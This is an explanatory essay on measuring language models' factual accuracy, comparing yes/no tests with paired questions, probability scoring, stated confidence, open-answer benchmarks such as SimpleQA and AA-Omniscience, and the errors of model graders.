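For someone who asks a chatbot to check a claim, knowing how much a "true" should change their mind is more useful than knowing the chatbot's accuracy on a test. The business hypotheses allow a rough estimate. If 76% were supported, then 79% of those that GPT-5 mini called true were supported, so a "true" raised the probability by three points. The increase would be smaller if the share supported was higher. The model's rare "false" answers could have been much more informative or only slightly more, depending on the share supported, which is unknown.

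These figures don't apply to other kinds of claim. The share of claims that are true is different for a user who asks only about doubtful ones than for a journal, and a widely debunked rumour is easier to reject than a plausible hypothesis that failed. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Because the test used only false narratives, it can't show whether the chatbots also accept true claims.

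Real claims are also often partly true. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, uses six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models predicted these ratings for more than 6,000 claims. A true/false version would have had to drop the middle ratings or count each one as true or false.

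The web pages a chatbot finds also affect its accuracy. When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues added three passages from Google to the prompt, the models rarely failed if all three gave the right answer, but accuracy dropped sharply on two of the three question sets if all three were wrong. A test without web search may therefore underestimate a chatbot's accuracy on well-covered subjects and overestimate it where the top results are misleading.

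The models in these studies also go out of date quickly. The business study used the free version of ChatGPT in both years, when OpenAI already offered stronger models. Wu and colleagues published their results 16 months after testing the chatbots. A test can also become impossible to repeat when a model is replaced. Barkett and colleagues wanted to replicate earlier work on truth-bias but could no longer access the original GPT-3.5, so they used GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the neutral prompt, it called 53% of messages truthful, compared with 99% for the AI models in the earlier work. Because the texts also differed, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the model.

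## Alternatives that keep two answers but record more

An evaluator can keep yes/no questions and still recover much of what a single accuracy figure leaves out. They can ask each question together with its opposite, record the probability the model gives an answer instead of the word it outputs, or ask the same question many times. Each method requires more questions, more model calls or more access to the model than an ordinary test.

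### Asking a question and its opposite

Paired scoring works like this:

1. Write two questions about the same fact so that exactly one of them has the answer yes.
2. Ask them in separate conversations.
3. Give a point if the model gets both right and nothing otherwise.

*MME* (2023), a benchmark for models that read images, asks two questions about every picture, one with the correct answer yes and one with the correct answer no. It reports ordinary accuracy and "accuracy+", the percentage of pictures with both questions answered correctly. A model that always answers yes has an accuracy of 50% and an accuracy+ of 0. A model that guesses each answer independently, answering yes with probability *q*, gets both questions right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. MME scores each subtask by adding the two percentages, so a model that always answers yes gets 50 points out of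 200.

The 25% figure holds only if the two guesses are independent. Suppose a model has no information about which of two rivers is longer and guesses the first. It will answer yes to "Is A longer than B?" and no to "Is A shorter than B?" Over many such pairs, it will get both answers right about half the time and both wrong the rest, for a score of about 50%. Pairing therefore removes the advantage of always giving the same answer, but a model that guesses consistently can still score well above 25%.

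The conversations have to be separate because a model that sees its first answer may make its second answer consistent with the first. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies this kind of influence with 3,600 ordered pairs of yes/no questions about 120 things.

Most of the evidence that linked scoring works comes from image tests. *NaturalBench* (2024) asks two questions about each of two images and gives a point only if all four answers are right. GPT-3.5, which couldn't see the images, did no better than chance. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) still scores NaturalBench this way. A test of factual recall could use the same layout by asking, for both Canberra and Wellington, whether the city is in Australia and whether it is in New Zealand. A model that said yes to every question about Australia would get no point.

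*MMEvalPro* (2024) gives credit only if a model gets three linked multiple-choice questions right. The gap between people and the best models was about 8 points on the original benchmarks and over 30 points under this rule. Some of that increase follows from the scoring rule alone. If people are right 95% of the time, models are right 87% of the time, and errors are independent, requiring three correct answers turns the 8-point gap into a 20-point gap.

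Pairing also makes a score less precise. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points. The same questions make 500 pairs, and a pair score of 64% has a standard error of 2.1 points.

### Taking the lower of two accuracies

A simpler method, which doesn't need paired questions, is to report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, then take the lower figure. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, which tests inference rather than factual recall, calls this the "competence floor". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, a coin flip scores 50%, and a perfect model scores 100%. The smallest Qwen3 model said yes to almost everything, so its floor was only 9.5% even though its overall accuracy was 54.8%.

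The two rules are mathematically related. With hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, and one yes-question and one no-question in each pair,

$$H - F \;\le\; \text{pair score} \;\le\; \min(H,\ 1 - F).$$

The upper limit is the competence floor, because a model must answer both questions in a pair correctly to get the pair right. The lower limit depends on how many pairs the errors could affect. If a model misses 10% of the yes-questions and 50% of the no-questions, those errors affect at most 60% of the pairs, so it gets at least 40% right. The table gives both limits for models A and B from the earlier example, and for the third model with the same *d′* but no lean.

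| | Yes-items right | No-items right | Possible pair scores | Pair score if errors are unrelated | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 40–50% | 45% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 40–50% | 45% | 50% |
| Third model | 74% | 74% | 48–74% | 55% | 74% |
| Always yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0–50% | 25% | 50% |

Model A can tell true from false, but its floor is the same as a coin flip's, so a floor of 50% or less doesn't prove that a model is guessing. According to the benchmark's abstract, only 9 of 29 models exceed random chance, which is true of their floors but not of their ability to tell the items apart. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, has a floor of 45.5%, but it was right on about 80% of the no-items, so its balanced accuracy was about 63%.

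The floor is also slightly too low on short tests, because the lower of two noisy scores tends to fall below both true values. With 100 items of each kind, random guessing would average a floor of about 47% rather than 50%. The pair score avoids this problem and checks both answers about the same fact, but only if the two questions really are opposites.

### Writing true opposites

Reversing a question by adding "not" can test whether a model handles negation instead of whether it knows the fact. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Llama-3.1 was right on 95.5% of positive prompts and 54.6% of negated ones. *NegT2IBench* (2026) found a similar problem with models that judge whether an image matches a description. These models agreed with people less on negated statements, and less still when the questions themselves were negative.

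The wording of the negation also affects accuracy. In the probability-operator benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. This may not reflect bad reasoning, since "Is it not correct that...?" can invite agreement in English. The largest drop in accuracy was 64 points, for a Gemma 4 model.

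*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) avoids negation by changing what the sentence says about its subject, pairing "The Sun is a star" with "The Sun is a planet." Both sentences in each pair are affirmative, but they aren't strict opposites. A model could reject both without contradicting itself, so such a pair tests two related facts.

Paired comparison questions come closer to true opposites. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) has 4,834 pairs of questions about whether one thing is larger or smaller than another, made by changing the comparison and the order of the two things. Unless the two are equal, the correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair. This works only for facts that involve a quantity or an order.

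With any of these methods, it helps to report how the pairs failed. Two yes answers or two no answers suggest an answer preference or a misread question, while two wrong answers that are logically consistent suggest a false belief or a consistent guess. For open questions, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) takes the questions a model answered correctly and checks whether it repeats the same answer when the question is negated. Doing the same with yes/no pairs would show how many failures appear only with the negation.

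### Turning "yes" and "no" into a probability

If the evaluator can see the model's token probabilities, one question can provide much more than one word. The steps are:

1. Calculate the relative probability of yes, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), and call it *p*.
2. Repeat with the answer words in the other order ("No or Yes") and average the results.
3. Compare *p* with the correct answer.

The Brier score does the last step. If *o* is 1 when the correct answer is yes and 0 when it is no, then over *N* questions

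$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Suppose the correct answer is yes:

| Probability of yes | Recorded answer | Accuracy | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.51 | Yes | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | No | 0 | 0.81 |

The first two cases count equally toward accuracy but have different Brier scores. A program that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, a useful baseline.

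The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a model believes that yes has a probability *b* of being right but reports *p*, its expected penalty is

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = (p-b)^2 + b(1-b),$$

which is smallest when *p* = *b*. Exaggerating makes the score worse on average, and so does hedging. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a penalty threshold as with abstentions.

The Brier score also distinguishes models C and D from the earlier example, which have the same accuracy. C is always 75% confident, so its expected score is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. D's certain answers score 0 and its guesses score 0.25 each, so its expected score is 0.125.

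A single score still combines a model's ability to rank true statements above false ones with its ability to give well-calibrated probabilities. It also doesn't show whether the model is over- or underconfident, which *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent* (2024) measures separately as bias.

### How well the probabilities work

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) presented an early version of the method. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as asking a model to judge a claim or a proposed answer, then using the probability of the word "True" as the model's confidence.

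Srey and colleagues tested this and other methods on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The probability of "True" alone had an average Brier score of 0.379. Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" lowered the score to 0.269, which is still worse than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%. The AUC was 0.69, so the models could partly tell true statements from false ones, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

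The researchers also reversed the calculation, measuring the probability the model assigned to the statement after a prompt describing a true statement and after one describing a false statement. The ratio of the two probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.241, slightly better than a constant guess, with about the same AUC. These results come from small models, and larger ones may do better.

Poorly sized probabilities can be recalibrated with labelled questions. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, did this for Llama 2 7B on BoolQ, with about 2,500 questions for calibration and 10,156 for testing. For each test question, they fitted a curve from the model's score to the share of yes answers, first as though the correct answer were no and then as though it were yes. The curve could rise or stay level but never fall. They combined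 the two resulting probabilities, *p*₀ and *p*₁, as

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}.$$

Values of 0.70 and 0.74, for example, give an estimate of 0.71. A wide gap between the two values indicates that the estimate is uncertain. The method was consistently better calibrated than temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one constant.

Calibration on one test may not carry over to another with a different share of false statements. Srey and colleagues varied that share from 10% to 90% but kept the share assumed in their reversed method at 50%. The method's average calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. Supplying the true share lowered the error to as little as 0.04, but an evaluator often won't know what share of the claims users ask about will be false.

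### Asking the model how confident it is

Many deployed models don't expose token probabilities, so the evaluator has to ask the model to state a probability. For a yes/no test, the simplest request is the probability that the statement is true. If the model instead gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, the evaluator has to convert "no, 80%" to a 20% probability of yes before computing the Brier score.

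Models use few of the values on such scales. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on multiple-choice questions and school maths problems. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. These replies have a Brier score of 0.21 as predictions of whether each answer was right. If the model had given 79 each time, the score would have improved to 0.17.

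A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for all six models and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check. For GPT-5.2, a measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, similar to *d′*, rose from 1.84 to 1.92. A scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. The gain from 0–20 is small, but switching takes no extra work, and rounding to steps of five percentage points loses little information.

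Dai and Wang's results suggest that it would be a mistake to record confidence in a yes/no answer on a scale from 50 to 100, even though that confidence shouldn't fall below 50%. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 40 and then 60, GPT-5.2's measure fell from 1.84 to 1.62 and then 1.38, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. Asking for the probability that a statement is true keeps the full scale in use. Dai and Wang didn't test yes/no questions, so their results may not carry over exactly.

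### Requiring the same success every time

Another approach is to credit an item only if the model answers it correctly on repeated tries and in closely related versions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, 316 of which include an image. The answers are short texts, numbers, lists and some lettered choices rather than yes or no, and a few tasks with less fixed answers have scoring rules.

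The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. The variants can have different answers, as when one asks for the colour of the second letter of each word and another asks for the third. Kelly and colleagues sampled six replies to each prompt. If *c* of the six are right, the estimated chance that four tries would all be right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

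A prompt scores 1 if all six replies are right, 1/3 if five are and 1/15 if four are. The product of a family's four prompt scores estimates the chance that 16 tries, four per prompt, would all be right. A single wrong reply out of 24 cuts the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% under the stricter rule. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had been spread randomly across prompts, it would have got all 16 tries right on about 70% of them. It actually did so on 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated on certain prompts. Averaged over 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes.

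The stricter rule also widens the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra when scored on a single try and 29.4 points behind when a model had to pass all 16. Refusals account for 4.4 points of the larger gap, because Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures. They also kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks.

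On a yes/no test, a model that always says yes gives stable answers and gets every yes-item right on every try. Kelly and colleagues avoid this problem because the answers they use are mostly open. Stable answers can also be wrong, as some of ChatGPT's verdicts on the business hypotheses were. The versions of each fact should therefore include some whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no. At temperature zero, repeating the same wording will add little, and most of the useful variation will come from the rewordings.

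### A worked reporting table

Suppose a test has 500 pairs of opposite questions, with each question worded three ways, and the evaluator asks every wording four times, for a total of 12,000 replies. Every result in the table except stability comes from the first reply to the first wording of each question. The second column shows results for an imaginary model, and the third shows results for a program that always prints "yes".

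| Measure | Imaginary model | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy on yes-items | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on no-items | 70% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Pairs with both answers right | 64% | 0% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 0 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.38 | −3.09 |
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Stability: questions right on all 12 replies | 66% | 50% |

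The program's *d′* and *c* use the log-linear correction, and its Brier score counts each "yes" as a probability of 1. The model's Brier score is calculated by assuming that the model was 95% confident in 600 answers, of which 560 were right, and 70% confident in the other 400, of which 240 were right. Under that assumption, the model was somewhat overconfident, mostly on the answers it was less sure of.

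The model's negative criterion matches its lower accuracy on no-items, since it accepts claims too readily.

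## Alternatives that drop the two-answer format

Paired questions and probabilities improve a yes/no test, but they still give the model a claim to judge, whereas an open question requires it to supply the answer. Asked for the capital of Guinea-Bissau, a model has to produce "Bissau" or decline to answer, and a blind guess will almost always be wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, report that GPT-4o-mini answered 99% of the questions in their open test, SimpleQA, and got fewer than 9% right. Guessing on a balanced yes/no test would have scored about 50%. The drawback of open questions is that each answer has to be graded, usually by another language model.

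### Short questions with three grades

Each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions has one undisputed short answer that shouldn't change over time. A second annotator answered every question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and OpenAI's researchers dropped the question if the two disagreed. Annotators also had to write questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong. A SimpleQA score therefore measures performance on difficult, often obscure facts and is weak evidence of how often a model errs in ordinary use.

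A ChatGPT-based grader compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is F1, the combination of precision and recall that Luo and colleagues use for their true/false sets. With *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers to *N* questions, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + c + i}.$$

Each extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. Answering therefore raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is above *F*/2. This threshold can't exceed 50%, and one of the two answers to a yes/no question is always at least 50% likely, so abstaining on such a question never improves F1 on average. On an open question, a blind guess's chance of being right is usually far below the threshold. A model can still raise its F1 with answers that are probably wrong, however. If its F1 is 40%, it gains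 on average from answering whenever it is more than 20% sure.

The best model in the original results, o1-preview, got 42.7% of the questions right and had an F1 of 44.8%. A year later, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. The original had wrong and disputed reference answers, and 119 of its questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. The Google researchers removed near-duplicates and some of the easiest questions, balanced the topics, checked the answers against sources and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. On the new set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, at 55.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 52.3%. With web search, models got nearly everything right, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model remembers.

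Two of the other results show that models with nearly the same F1 score can behave very differently. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2%. Claude got 19.2% of the questions right and 16.3% wrong, and declined the other 64.5%. Gemini got 27.8% right and 69.1% wrong, and declined only 3.1%. A user who wants as many right answers as possible should prefer Gemini, and one who would be harmed by a wrong answer should prefer Claude.

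When a model declines to answer, it is also harder to tell what it knows. Epoch AI, a research group, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that in its own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The models it retested went from declining 15% of questions on average to declining under 1%. Epoch AI now reports plain accuracy, which better indicates how much a model can recall but no longer shows whether the model would have admitted not knowing.

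### An index that subtracts errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, deduct a point for every wrong answer. They work at Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. Their test originally had 6,000 open questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the counts are *c*, *p*, *i* and *a*,

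$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right. A one-point penalty never makes abstaining the better choice on a yes/no question, but it often does on an open question, where a model that doesn't know the answer usually has much less than a 50% chance of guessing it.

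Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on an early Artificial Analysis leaderboard, even though it was slightly more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 56% and an index of 16, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55% and an index of 33. Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which was 40% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

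| Per 100 questions | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 22 |
| Partly right or declined | 4 | 23 |
| Index | 56 − 40 = 16 | 55 − 22 = 33 |
| Hallucination rate | 40/44 = 91% | 22/45 = 49% |

The newer model gave one fewer right answer and 18 fewer wrong ones, so it would have ranked second on accuracy alone, even though the older model almost never declined a question it couldn't answer. On these rounded figures, the newer model would have ranked first with any penalty above about 0.06 of a point per error.

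On later boards, too, the most accurate model did not have the highest index score. On one from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but came third on the index with 20. On another, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but its index score of 43 was one point below GPT-6 Astra's.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions from the set that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. The new version has 3,000 questions, which the company keeps private (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Most models score lower on it, so its results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both measures in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which means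 it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined to answer.

An index of this kind also has weaknesses. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper. Declining is an even easier way to improve the hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that knows little, has one of the lowest rates on the current board, at 8%. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking and gives accuracy twice the weight. Jackson and colleagues also point out that GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, so the wording may suit models from the same family.

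### Comparing a free answer with a reference

All of these tests use answer matching. A model answers a question without seeing any options. A second model, the matcher, then receives the question, the reply and a reference answer, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. For example, it may have to match "the Swiss capital, Bern" with "Bern", which doesn't require being able to answer the question itself.

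Chandak and colleagues compared this method with several others. They began with difficult problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, because a rule-based program can check free-form answers to them. They measured each method's agreement with that program using Scott's π, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| How the answers were scored | Agreement (π) |
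|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option with the highest probability, with no options shown | 0.07 |

In the true/false row, the model got credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But with averages near 50%, a π of 0.43 means the two methods disagreed on roughly 28% of the problems. A true/false test can therefore estimate average accuracy well and still be a poor guide to which problems a model can solve.

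For questions in ordinary language, two people graded 800 replies from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two difficult exam-style benchmarks. The analysis covers the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single answer. The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small ones came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them came from accepting wrong answers.

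Hiding the options lowered some models in the rankings, such as R1 Distill Llama 70B, and raised others, such as GPT-4.1 Nano. These changes probably come from the answer format rather than the choice of grader, because the rankings stayed very stable when the researchers swapped one grader for another.

Across 17 models, grading answers by matching with DeepSeek-V3 cost no more in total than multiple choice, and matching with Llama-4 Scout could cost less. Models wrote longer replies when they saw options, because they often solved the problem first and then went through the options if their answer wasn't among them. Replacing yes/no questions may not save money in the same way, because they can be answered in one word.

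Answer matching doesn't work for every question. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, as with "Which of these is a mammal?" Dropping the unsuitable ones removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only with a matcher would arouse suspicion. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, also favour having models write and explain their own answers.

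### Checking long answers claim by claim

Many chatbot replies are several paragraphs long and contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early way of scoring such text. A model writes a biography, and FActScore splits it into individual claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports.

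This measures whether a model's claims are correct, but not whether it left anything out. A biography with only five safe claims would score 100%. As with FEVER, a claim can also be true without Wikipedia supporting it.

A model can get a fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one, as ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš found in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025). For each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure, they used OpenAI's o3-mini to write five short questions and one long question that asked for all five facts. After correcting the questions by hand, they tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Unlike FActScore, their test has a reference answer for each fact, and they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each reply got the fact right.

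All but the two smallest models were more accurate on the short questions. Each model was right in both formats or wrong in both on roughly 73% to 78% of the facts. That is more agreement than chance would produce, since a model with 40% accuracy in each format would agree on 52% of facts if its results in the two formats were unrelated. But most of the agreement came from facts that the models got wrong in both formats.

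Some of the mismatches are probably grading errors. The judge disagreed with a human on 8.0% of short answers and 5.2% of long ones. If those were independent mistakes by the judge, exactly one of a fact's two grades would be wrong about 12% of the time, which would turn a match into a mismatch or the reverse. An observed mismatch rate of 25% would then imply a true rate of about 17%. The gap between short and long answers is likely to be real, but smaller than measured.

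In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Errors also clustered: after three wrong facts in a row, the next was right 24% of the time, compared with 45% at the start of the comparison. The researchers interpret this as errors leading to more errors, but the difficulty of the topics could produce the same pattern. Half of the topics were obscure, and a model that gets three facts about an obscure topic wrong is likely to get the fourth wrong whatever it has already written. The decline from the first fact to the fifth may also be partly due to o3-mini asking about better-known facts first. Comparing short-answer accuracy at each position would show how much of the decline comes from the length of the answer.

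Short open questions are closer to ordinary use than yes/no questions are. If accuracy on short answers overstates how accurate a model is in long replies, a yes/no score is an even less direct guide to accuracy in those replies.

### Errors made by the grader

In each of these designs, the tested model no longer says yes or no, but the grader does. It has a hit rate *h*, the share of right answers it accepts, and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, the accuracy on the scoreboard is

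$$a_{\text{observed}} = ah + (1-a)f.$$

A lenient grader inflates the scores of weak models most, because they give more wrong answers that it could accept, while a strict grader mostly lowers the scores of strong models. Suppose a grader misjudges 8% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones, the same overall error rate as for the short answers above. A model with a true accuracy of 20% would score about 25%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 75%. Grading errors count double in an index that subtracts wrong answers, because a model whose wrong answer is accepted gains a point and also avoids losing one.

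In published checks, the error rates of model graders range from under 1% to about 14%, with the highest rate for a judge that had no reference answer. The checks differ in what they measure.

| Grader | Compared with | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-based grader for SimpleQA (2024) | Researchers' reading of 300 graded replies | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, short answers (2025) | A human grader | 8.0% |
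| Gemini 2.5 Flash, long answers (2025) | A human grader | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a matcher, mathematics (2025) | A rule-based program | About 1.5%, calculated from π |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference, mathematics (2025) | A rule-based program | About 14%, calculated from π |

Grading without a language model can be much less accurate. In Cacioli's 2026 experiment, the automatic scorer rejected 30.1% of correct answers. Jackson and colleagues chose the AA-Omniscience grader because it agreed with human grading better than three alternatives did, but they don't give its error rate.

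A grader with a low overall error rate can also misjudge a large share of the answers it marks wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, but 15 of them were right. Those 15 were only 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the supposed errors. As models approach a perfect score, a growing share of their apparent errors may be the grader's mistakes or faults in the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty.

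Benchmark designers also have to decide how strict grading should be. The original SimpleQA grader rejected an answer of 8,333 UN volunteers because the reference was 8,282. When Haas and colleagues replaced such references with acceptable ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. The AA-Omniscience grader's instructions are inconsistent. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28.

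Whether a reply counts as an abstention also depends on the grader's judgement. Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA grader mark each reply ten times with high randomness, then read the replies on which its verdicts varied most. Some were right answers with extra detail, and some were approximate numbers. Others said the information didn't exist or was hard to find, or discussed the question without answering it. The grader's verdicts on those last replies varied between wrong and not attempted. The choice between these labels doesn't affect plain accuracy, but it changes the F1 score, and relabelling one reply in a set of a hundred questions can move the AA-Omniscience index by one point.

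These errors are small compared with the effect of guessing on a yes/no test. With a grader that accepts 8% of wrong answers, a model that knew nothing and guessed every answer would score about 8% on open questions, compared with 50% on a balanced yes/no test with perfect grading. The grader's task is also easier than the tested model's, because the grader has the reference answer. Claim-by-claim checking has less of this advantage. A checker with no reference answer has to find a relevant passage for each claim and decide whether it supports the claim, much as systems do in FEVER. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, a flawless answer with 30 claims has a 79% chance of losing credit for at least one.

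If a grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same for every model, its errors shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order. The rates may differ, however, because some models reply with a bare name and others with a paragraph. An evaluator can check by grading a sample of each model's answers by hand and then solving the formula for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{a_{\text{observed}} - f}{h - f}.$$

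For a false-alarm rate of about 5%, a sample of 200 wrong answers gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.
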